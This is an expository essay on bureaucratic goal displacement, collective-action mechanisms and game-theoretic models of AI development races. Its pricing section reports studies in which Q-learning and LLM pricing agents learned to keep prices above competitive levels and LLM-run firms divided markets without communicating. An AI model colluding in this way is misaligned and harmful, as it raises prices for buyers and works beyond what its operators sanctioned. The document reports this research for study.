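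Goal displacement becomes a serious criticism when the 20 failures are easy to recognise and officials still refuse to add an exception. Merton thought this was likely, because officials who have come to see the rules as symbols seldom fully realise that the rules are failing.

Merton's later essay *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957) gives a reason to be careful with the word "irrational". The Hopi, a Native American people, held ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies did not affect the weather, and outsiders called them superstition. But the ceremonies brought scattered members of the group together and strengthened their shared identity. Merton called this kind of effect a latent function, meaning a useful consequence that the participants neither intend nor recognise. A manifest function is one they intend and recognise.

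An office procedure that no longer does its official job may therefore survive because it does another one. A weekly safety meeting that never finds a fault might still be the only time two departments talk to each other. That contact would explain why the meeting continues and be a reason to keep it. But it would not make the product safer, and relying on the meeting to catch faults would still be a mistake.

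### Competition between organisations

Merton's 1940 argument concerns what happens inside a single organisation. His officials do not respond to rivals and face no payoffs like those of A and B. The argument cannot explain why both companies release early, since neither has become attached to a rule.

Merton mentions competition once, as a partial cure. A dissatisfied customer of a private firm can switch to another firm, but a person refused by a government office usually has no other office to try. If Balchen had been a bank's customer, another bank could have won his account by being more flexible.

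This remedy depends on conditions that may not hold for AI companies. Customers must be able to see the failure, but a buyer cannot easily tell which tests a developer skipped. At least one competitor must do things differently. The people harmed must also be customers, because people who never bought the product cannot take their business elsewhere. In the example of A and B, competition causes the problem that Merton hoped it would ease.

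### Selznick, Gouldner and Blau

Three sociologists who had studied with Merton tested his ideas in real organisations, and each found a different way for goals to go astray.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the American South. The agency wanted local support, so it ran much of its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to better-off farmers. It came to defend those farmers' interests, even against other federal programmes meant for poorer ones. The agency's goals shifted because it gave power to partners who had goals of their own, and this did not require anyone there to treat a rule as an end in itself.

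Alvin Gouldner thanked Merton for criticising every part of the research behind *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), a study of a gypsum mine and the factory beside it. Gouldner found that the effect of a rule depended on who wanted it. Managers and workers both ignored the factory's no-smoking rule, which came from the insurance company, until an inspector visited. Both groups supported the safety rules, which involved a good deal of paperwork. Rules against absence, which managers imposed on the workers, caused resentment. Workers also learned from these rules the least they could do without getting into trouble, and many then did no more. When managers responded with closer supervision, tension rose further.

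If Gouldner was right, Merton's first step is too general, because an office can demand obedience to many kinds of rules and get different reactions to each. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) similarly distinguishes rules that help employees do their work better, such as a repair manual that mechanics can understand and correct, from rules that mainly force them to comply.

Peter Blau's *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955) comes closest of the three to the problem of separate choices. One office he studied was a state employment agency where managers tracked how many jobs each interviewer filled. Some interviewers began hiding job openings from their colleagues so that they could fill the jobs themselves. In the section where this was common, the interviewers who competed hardest filled the most jobs. But another section, whose members shared their openings, filled more jobs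 overall. This fits the pattern of a social dilemma, in which a choice that helps the individual hurts the group, although two sections of one office are too few to prove that competition caused the difference.

Blau also disagreed with Merton's view that a safe career made officials timid. He concluded that officials who felt secure in their jobs and among their colleagues were more willing to accept change, and that anxious ones used the rules to protect themselves.

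### Kohn's survey

Melvin Kohn, an American sociologist, tested the idea of the rigid official on a much larger scale in *Bureaucratic Man* (1971). He used 1964 interviews with a national sample of 3,101 American men in civilian jobs. He measured how bureaucratic each man's workplace was mainly by how many levels of supervision it had. The interviewers measured intellectual flexibility by setting small problems, such as giving all the arguments a man could think of for and against allowing cigarette commercials on television.

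Kohn found that men in bureaucratic organisations were slightly but consistently more intellectually flexible, more open to new experience and more self-directed than men in other workplaces. This was partly because bureaucracies employed better-educated men, but Kohn gave more weight to working conditions. Bureaucracies offered much better protection against dismissal, somewhat higher pay and more complex work.

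Kohn's results challenge the second of Merton's four steps, in which the discipline of the office makes its staff rigid. They also count against Merton's explanation for that step, because job security, which he expected to make staff timid, was associated with flexibility, as Blau would have predicted. The challenge is indirect, because Kohn did not ask whether the men had come to value their employer's rules for their own sake. He also did not examine how their organisations treated unusual cases, so his results do not test the fourth step.

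A single round of interviews also could not show whether complex work makes people flexible or flexible people find complex work. Kohn and his colleagues interviewed some of the men again in 1974 and found that work and flexibility affected each other, with work having the larger effect.

Later research is divided. *Values of Bureaucratic Work* (Racko, 2015) compared 582 employed senior managers with 93 self-employed ones in five European countries. The employed managers cared less about conformity, security and tradition, and more about new experience and independence, which agrees with Kohn. But they also put more value on power and achievement, and less on equality and caring for others. Racko points out that Kohn had not measured such values. Senior managers also have the most freedom to change an organisation's rules, so we may learn little from their values about the clerks who apply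 those rules.

The strongest evidence against Kohn's picture comes from an Australian study, *In Praise of Bureaucracy?* (Matheson, 2007), which drew on staff surveys, interviews with 20 current and former public servants, and Matheson's three and a half years in two government departments. In a 1992 survey of the Australian Taxation Office, half the staff had low involvement in their jobs and only 21 per cent had strong involvement. Recruits who scored high on the selection test, essentially an intelligence test, were more likely to leave early. Matheson had no comparison group of workers outside bureaucracy, and he found some of his interviewees through personal contacts. His findings may still be compatible with Kohn's, because the junior staff he described spent their days filing, copying and checking, while Kohn attributed much of the flexibility he found to complex work.

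Matheson's colleagues do not fit Merton's account either. Merton's official cares too much about the rules, but many of these people hardly cared about their work. Matheson recalls that during one heat wave they gathered around a thermometer to see whether it had reached the temperature at which the safety rules let them go home. A bored official may apply a rule as literally as a devoted one because that takes the least effort. An office could therefore fail people like Balchen even if its staff had never developed the devotion to rules that Merton describes in his second step.

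## Four ways in which separate choices add up

AI companies might all release under-tested models because each gains by doing so, because each expects the others to do so, because they copy one another, or because the careful companies have gone out of business. Anyone trying to prevent such releases needs to know which cause is at work, since a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Why "the system wanted it" explains nothing

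People often explain a bad result by pointing to whoever benefits from it. Elster, in his essay for *Analytical Marxism*, edited by Roemer (1986), criticised this habit in functional explanations, which explain a pattern of behaviour by its useful effects.

One of Elster's examples is that firms tend to adopt labour-saving machines when wages rise. Some Marxists explained this by saying that such machines serve capital, because lower demand for workers brings wages down again. Elster replied that "capital is not a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move". Each firm decides for itself, and one firm's machines hardly affect the general level of wages.

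The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* discusses a related claim, that capitalists keep a pool of people unemployed to hold wages down. To do so, each firm would have to stop hiring while another worker would still add to its profit. Its rivals would get most of the benefit of the lower wages, so the firm has good reason to keep hiring. Firms can therefore share an interest without any of them having a reason to act on it.

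A benefit can also be a side effect. Elster takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the subjects of ancient rulers resigned themselves to their position without being manipulated by the rulers. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, but severe inequality explains both why it arose and why it was so useful.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation, arguing that a benefit can explain a practice if we have good evidence that the practice appears whenever it would be beneficial, even before we know how this happens. Someone might later find that people introduced the practice deliberately, or that organisations without it died out. Elster found this hard to fault in principle but thought it seldom helped, because there are too few historical cases to establish such a pattern. The rise of capitalism, for instance, is only one case.

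### From conditions to choices and back

The American sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), set out what a fuller explanation needs. It starts with a social condition, goes down to the people or organisations involved, and comes back up to the social result. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, turns the three steps of Coleman's diagram into questions, which we can ask about companies A and B:

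1. How does the condition affect the actors? The market rewards whoever releases first, so a head start is worth 3 to each company.
2. How do they then behave? Each releases early.
3. How does their behaviour produce the result? The two head starts cancel out, but the two accident risks add up, so each company gets 2 instead of 6.

Most of the explanation is in the last step. Ylikoski stresses that social results are rarely a simple sum of what individuals do.

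Coleman thought that Weber had left this step out of *The Protestant Ethic*. Weber said almost nothing about how methodical individuals together came to form a capitalist economy, which needs some people to become employers and others to work for them. Coleman made the same complaint about theories that trace revolutions to frustration. A country may be full of frustrated people and have no revolution, because a revolution also takes organisation.

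An explanation can be useful without going down to the level of individuals. Violent crime in the United States fell steeply in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if statisticians could show that the cause was a smaller share of young men in the population, they would have made a real discovery without knowing what any offender was thinking. By Coleman's test, an explanation is detailed enough when people can use it to decide how to intervene, and the actors in it may be companies instead of persons. For A and B, the explanation has to include at least the companies' payoffs, because a new law or a rival's promise can only work by changing what each company gains or expects.

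### Four mechanisms and three questions

We can compare the mechanisms by asking three questions about each. Would it solve the problem if every actor could see where the choices were leading? Would it solve the problem if the actors could discuss their plans? Would it help if one actor alone held back?

**Social dilemma driven by externalities.** Ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* made this mechanism famous. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 10 but costs the herders a total of 20 in lost grazing, split evenly among them. The owner bears only 2 of that cost, so she gains 8 whatever the others do. If all ten add a cow, each earns 10 but loses 20.

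Foreseeing the outcome does not help the herders any more than it helped companies A and B. Talking does not change the payoffs either, so each herder still gains by breaking a promise to hold back. A promise can work if the herders can enforce it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that some communities manage this, especially small groups with clear boundaries, a way to monitor members and penalties that rise with repeated offences. If only one herder holds back, she loses 8 and spares the others a combined loss of 18, but they still gain by adding their own cows.

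A **coordination failure** is a bad equilibrium that persists because no actor can reach a better one alone. The usual example is the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters who pursue a stag together will catch it, and each gets meat worth 5. A hunter who pursues the stag alone gets nothing. Either can catch a hare, worth 2, without help. If each expects the other to chase hares, both chase hares, although both would prefer the stag. A hunter should choose the stag if she thinks her partner is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same, because at 40 per cent the stag's expected value is 5 × 0.4 = 2, the same as a hare's.

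Cooperation is harder in a larger group. Suppose the hunt needs ten people, and each of the other nine is 90 per cent likely to turn up, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine turn up is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39 per cent. The tenth hunter should therefore chase a hare, even though she thinks each of the others will probably turn up.

Elster calls this structure the Assurance Game. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, the hunters need to know one another's motives and information, so it is not enough for each to see that the stag is better. Talking usually works, because hunters who have agreed on the stag gain nothing by breaking the agreement. If there are only two hunters, one can also solve the problem by setting off first where the other can see her, but with ten, her example might not be enough.

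Merton's bank run has the same structure, so it does not fit the framework in which Dasdan includes it. That framework requires the harmful choice to be best whatever others do.

**Imitation under uncertainty.** *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. It argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force behind the rationalisation that Weber described. Governments and other powerful bodies impose similar structures, and professionals carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next. Organisations also copy one another when they are unsure what works. Managers who each try to improve their own organisation can therefore make all of them more alike.

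Economists use a simple model called an information cascade to show how copying goes wrong. Suppose a new AI scheduling tool does not work, and each hospital that tries it has a 60 per cent chance of finding this out. The chance that the first two hospitals both get a misleading result and buy the tool is 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If they do, a third hospital sensibly buys it too, even if its own trial went badly, because two purchases outweigh one bad trial. Every later hospital is in the same position, and its purchase adds no new evidence. If 101 hospitals compared their trials instead, the majority result would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

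Foresight would solve this problem, since no hospital would buy a tool it knew was useless. Talking would also work if the hospitals shared their trial results and not just what they had bought. A single hospital that waits, runs a careful trial and publishes the results can help all the others. These solutions are weaker when managers copy each other to protect themselves, because a manager whose tool fails can expect more sympathy if every other hospital bought the same one.

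**Selection.** Competition can also change an industry without changing anyone's mind. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the firms that survive are those that make profits, whether through good planning or luck. Suppose that cautious firms and fast firms each start with half of a market and keep to their original policies. If the cautious firms grow by 2 per cent a year and the fast ones by 10 per cent, the cautious firms' share falls to 18 per cent after 20 years.

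Cohen suggested that selection could supply the mechanism missing from a functional explanation, but somebody has to show that selection is happening. Elster doubts that it works in society as it does in biology, because social conditions usually change faster than organisations can adapt. Selection also favours whatever earns money, so if customers paid enough extra for caution, the fast firms would shrink rather than the cautious ones.

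A cautious firm may foresee its decline perfectly and still be unable to prevent it. One firm's restraint doesn't help much, because its rivals take over the customers it loses. Talks between firms help only if they lead to a rule that also binds newcomers, since otherwise a new fast firm can enter and grow.

| Mechanism | Would foresight cure it? | Would talking cure it? | Would one actor's restraint help? |
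|---|---|---|---|
| Social dilemma | No | Only with enforcement | A little, at that actor's expense |
| Coordination failure | Not without confidence in the others | Usually | Sometimes, if the others can see it |
| Imitation under uncertainty | Yes, if it shows what works | Yes, if actors share their evidence | Yes, if the actor tests and publishes |
| Selection | No | Only with a rule that binds newcomers too | Rarely, because rivals take its place |

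Several mechanisms can operate at once, and the same behaviour fits more than one of them. Suppose a company says it is hurrying because its rivals are. If it would slow down once it was sure its rivals would too, the problem is a coordination failure, and reassurance could be enough. If it would instead use their slowdown to pull ahead, the problem is a social dilemma, and solving it requires an enforceable agreement.

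### Braess's paradox

An improvement that everyone is free to use can create a social dilemma. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess gave the best-known example in 1968, showing that a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, each going through one of two towns, X or Y. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the route through X and last on the route through Y. The drivers split evenly, because if one route were slower, some of them would switch. With 2,000 cars on each narrow road, every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

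The government now opens a free road between X and Y that takes almost no time to drive. The narrow road to X takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so it is always faster than the wide road to Y, which takes 45. From X, it is also faster to cross to Y and finish on the other narrow road, which takes at most 40 minutes, than to finish on the wide road, which takes 45. Using both narrow roads is therefore a dominant strategy. All 4,000 drivers do it, and every journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

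A driver who goes back to her old route through X needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. She loses 5 minutes and saves each of the other 3,999 drivers about 0.6 seconds, or about 40 minutes in total. Switching back would therefore benefit the drivers as a group but not her. If the government closed the new road, everyone would save 15 minutes.

The road lengthens journeys only when there are more than 3,000 drivers. With 2,000, it would cut the journey from 55 minutes to 40. Mathematicians have also proved that a new road cannot lengthen total travel time by more than a third when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, as they do here.

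Some real cases fit the paradox. Congestion in the surrounding area fell when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway. But closing a road can also lead people not to drive. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the total number of cars crossing the city's bridges fell. Faster traffic after a closure is therefore not enough to show that Braess's mechanism was the cause.

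### A good result that nobody planned

Unplanned results can also be good. The economist Friedrich Hayek emphasised that markets can produce a useful order that no participant intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with an early frost that damages the wheat crop. Sellers have less wheat to offer, buyers compete harder for it, and the price rises. Bakers who can easily use another grain then switch, which leaves more wheat for those who cannot, and none of them needs to know about the frost.

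This explanation has the same three steps as the story of A and B. But the higher price makes each baker take account of the wheat she leaves for others, whereas Company A pays nothing for the accident risk it imposes on B.

Sellers in a competitive market may face a social dilemma among themselves. Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle to a total of 100 buyers a day, and each kettle costs the shops 20. If both charge 30, each sells 50 kettles and earns 500. A shop that cuts its price to 29 sells all 100 and earns 900, so each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to 20 and their profits almost disappear. Both shops would have preferred to stay at 30, but their buyers save almost 1,000 a day, about as much as the shops lose. The low price is Pareto-inferior only if we leave out the buyers, so anyone who calls a result a social dilemma should specify which group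 faces it.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software may allow the shops to escape their dilemma. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion as independent pricing algorithms learning to keep prices above the competitive level, and traces the concept to about 2015. The concept became a major topic in 2020, when Emilio Calvano and colleagues published a study of simulated sellers that used Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, and it corrects its estimates as results come in. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that they did so without explicit communication.

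In the kettle market, one shop's program might try a price of 29 and earn 900 that day. The other shop's program cuts its price in response, and the next days bring little profit. The first program then lowers its estimate of what a price cut is worth. If both programs learn this, both stay at 30. *Institutional AI* adds that the stability of such prices depends on timing and on what each program can observe. A program that cannot see its rival's prices has trouble responding to a cut.

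Collusion also depends on how much each seller values future profits. Suppose a shop that undercuts the others earns 900 once, before a permanent price war ends its profits. If the shop values each day's profit at 80 per cent of the previous day's, earning 500 a day by charging 30 for ever is worth 500 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 2,500, so it keeps the price high. At 40 per cent, charging 30 is worth only about 833, so the shop takes the 900, and one such shop is enough to start the price war.

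Researchers have since studied LLMs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses work by Fish and colleagues, who found that LLM pricing agents could reach such prices without any instruction to collude. They claim to be the first to study this experimentally. *Institutional AI* describes other simulations in which LLM-run firms with lasting memory divided product markets among themselves without communicating directly.

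This evidence comes mostly from simplified markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that earlier studies typically used identical or nearly identical agents, and finds that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In real markets, automatic repricing is widespread among sellers on Amazon's marketplace, and Delta Air Lines has announced that it sets some domestic fares with generative AI, but this does not show that pricing software has raised prices.

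When algorithms do collude, the result is rational for the sellers as a group, since they have solved their social dilemma. But buyers face higher prices, and a customer who would have paid 25 for a kettle goes without one. The usual cures for a social dilemma would therefore harm buyers. Patience and a clear view of the other shop's prices help sellers collude, while customers benefit when a shop refuses to cooperate.

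## Models of competition between AI developers

Some economic models describe a development race, in which AI developers gain by reaching a capability first and may give up safety for speed. In these models, the patience and openness that help sellers collude also help developers slow down together, which could protect the public. The models differ on when rivals will hold back, mostly because they differ in a single assumption.

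### Cutting safety to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus *s*, so caution slows it down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

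A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

1. It can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
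2. It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Victory is then worth almost *s* − *d*.

The follower prefers to overtake if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With enmity of 0.5, the chance falls to 60 per cent. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

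This result is worse for both teams than if both had been completely safe. When enmity is 0.5, the leader gets 0.4 and the follower gets 0.2. With complete safety, the leader would still have won and got 1, and the follower would have got 0.5. But the follower would then have had a reason to cut its safety and overtake the leader.

### More teams and more information

Suppose that *n* teams have the same safety level, that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *m*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*m*, and turning a defeat into a victory is worth *es*. The cut also makes its AI less safe by *x*, but this hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *m*/(*ne*). If that figure is above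 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Adding teams therefore reduces safety, because each team expects to win less often and so seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity and *m* are both 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

More information also increases the danger here, because teams that know they are almost level cut back heavily on safety, and the occasional large lead does not make up for it.

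Neither effect always holds. If *m* is 4, so that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, two uninformed teams choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is just 0.1, going from two teams to three reduces the chance of disaster from about 39 to 37.5 per cent. The best of three teams is likely to be stronger than the best of two, and a stronger team has less need to cut corners.

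*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, drops the assumption that developers calculate their best strategy. Instead, developers copy whichever strategy seems to be earning more. When unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the prize is very large, copying tends to spread unsafe development until an unsafe developer's risk of disaster reaches about 78 per cent, even though the population as a whole does better with safe development once that risk exceeds 33 per cent.

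### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the models of Armstrong and his colleagues, a team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction of full speed. It represents what alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) and public institutions can handle.

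A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. Even a firm that has paused remains in danger until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Before a disaster, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

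The firms can *race* at full speed or *pace* themselves by moving as fast as the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing makes a firm's profit grow by 40 per cent a year and reduces its rival's growth by 20 points. The threshold advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits by 30 per cent a year. If both race, their profits grow by 20 per cent. If both pace, their profits grow by 10 per cent without risk, which makes each firm worth 1 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 5 years of current profit. The value of racing depends on the yearly rate of disaster above the threshold, which is assumed to be constant.

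| Yearly disaster rate | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Only pacing |

The boundaries in this example are 10 and 20 per cent. The upper one comes from the choice facing a firm that is slightly ahead, exactly at the threshold, and whose rival will race whatever happens. Racing at full speed instead of pacing at half speed adds 20 points to the leader's growth, but it also exposes the leader to disaster. If the disaster rate is above 20 per cent, the leader does better to pace for a while, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

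The lower boundary comes from comparing how the firms do when both race with how they do when both pace. If both race, each gains 20 points of growth from its own extra speed but loses 10 from its rival's extra speed, so both are better off pacing once the disaster rate exceeds 10 per cent. The gap between the two boundaries equals the harm that a firm's extra speed does to its rival.

When the risk is low, both firms are better off racing, so there is no social dilemma between them. The danger may still be unacceptable to everyone else, because the firms consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about society's losses would find it easier to pace.

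At intermediate risk, both firms prefer pacing, so racing is a coordination failure. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead considers pacing until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by pacing and 0.3448 by racing at once. If the rival will pace after catching up, the leader's pacing leads to permanent safety and earns it more than racing would.

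Faster progress in safety, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when risk rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. If safety starts far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to danger in the meantime.

### Hidden capabilities

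The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but AI companies use AI models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore includes a version in which a new capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay.

Pacing at intermediate risk depends on each firm's threat to speed up if the other does. If the rival responds only after a delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that the rival cannot close by racing too. The longer the delay, the larger the lead and the more tempting it is to cheat.

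With the invented figures above and a disaster rate of 15 per cent, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about three years. At 11 per cent, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about six months. If the delay is longer, the firms race although both would prefer to pace, so secrecy has turned a coordination failure into a social dilemma. Firms can sustain pacing through any delay if the risk is high enough, but they race even with complete openness if it is low enough.

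Openness therefore reduces danger in this model, whereas more information increases it in the model of Armstrong and his colleagues. The results differ because firms in this model keep adjusting and can use information to respond to a rival's acceleration, while teams in the Armstrong model choose a safety level once and can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased AI models.

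### The prize and the shared hazard

Neither model measures how much faster rival labs go than they would if they cooperated. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts this for three labs. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

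Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also keeps increasingly dangerous systems in use for longer. At the racing speed, an extra month lowers the total hazard by about 10.8 percentage points through added research time and raises it by about 2.6 points through longer use. If time did not produce safety knowledge, neither rivals nor a joint planner would have any reason to slow down.

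In Gan's calculation, the racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a rule that limits every lab, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 6 per cent. He chose the rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, so it may not be the best one for society. If the rule could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the probability would fall only to 47 per cent.

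Two forces make the labs go faster than the common rule would allow. One is competition for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. Someone wins the prize in any case, so a lab's gain from speed comes at its rivals' expense. The other is an externality, because a catastrophe at one lab would destroy the future profits of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss.

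Gan measures each force by the reduction in hazard that a lab would require to accept another month of delay. A larger required reduction means a faster race.

| Forces at work | Cut needed for one more month | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
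| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

If we remove the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If we remove the externality first, the probability falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the joint loss gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize.

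The size of each share also depends on how dangerous a full-speed race is.

| Share of the gap that the contest explains | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

The externality explains more than half of the gap, on average, at the lower level of risk, but the contest explains more at the higher level.

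These calculations use assumptions about a scenario, not estimates of what any lab is doing. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. He acknowledges that the contest's large role at racing speed follows mostly from this calibration.

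The calculation also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes half of computing power an equilibrium. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, below the 12 per cent limit. Gan argues that the risk in his model should be higher than general estimates because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. Even so, the direction of his results deserves more confidence than the figures.

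### More labs, open publication and one lab's restraint

In the main version of Gan's model, adding labs makes each lab race harder, because each takes into account a smaller share of the joint loss and has more rivals to take the prize from. Two labs would spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50 per cent, and four would spend 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 and then to 81 per cent.

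This version assumes that adding a lab adds no danger when all labs keep the same pace. If each new lab instead brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as the number of labs grows, but total risk still increased in the cases Gan calculated.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn also study fragmentation, the division of an industry among more labs, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to Gan, they find that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. A merger in their model would therefore change how the industry used its resources but not the total. In Gan's model, each lab brings additional computing power, so a merger would remove a whole research effort.

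If every lab published its capability findings openly and immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Their models would always be equally advanced, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Research by one lab would bring forward both the arrival date and the danger for all of them. Each lab would have one-third of the influence on both, so it would balance earlier arrival against the danger just as a joint planner would.

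Gan calls this an ideal that real releases do not reach. A lab can keep a head start by delaying publication or holding back its best work. Foreign competitors can also read the findings, a possibility his model leaves out. Publishing capability findings also differs from letting outsiders see how much a lab spends on safety, because only publishing the findings removes the lab's lead.

One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one lab slows to the 0.06 per cent the rule would require, its two rivals reduce their own shares only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

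That seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model firms can sustain pacing without outside enforcement. The results differ because Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, so a lab that breaks the pledge by speeding up never faces a response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival soon notices and starts racing. Which model is closer to reality depends on how quickly companies can detect an acceleration and whether they could still catch up by then.

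### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who want their country to race usually reason as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every mental task, to give whoever controls it the power to dominate everyone else. In their view, a state that holds back risks the worst possible outcome if its rival races, and gives up a chance to win outright if its rival holds back too.

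In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept much of this account but dispute the payoffs. They write mainly about states and change the usual payoff table in three steps. The numbers in the table only rank the outcomes.

| What happens | Advocates' payoffs | Step 1: more risk | Step 2: smaller prize | Step 3: gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
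| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step lowers the value of a race between the two states. Advocates of racing often hope that technical research will keep AGI under control, and that faster progress will give researchers better models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such research would not stop a government from misusing an obedient AGI, or a frightened rival from starting a war to prevent its completion. Racing also leaves less time for the research. If racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

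The second step reduces the value of winning, because domination may require a very large lead, which a rival might prevent by stealing the front-runner's model or sabotaging its data centres. The third step raises the value of mutual restraint, because states could agree on safety rules, check that others follow them and share research.

After the third step, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one-third.

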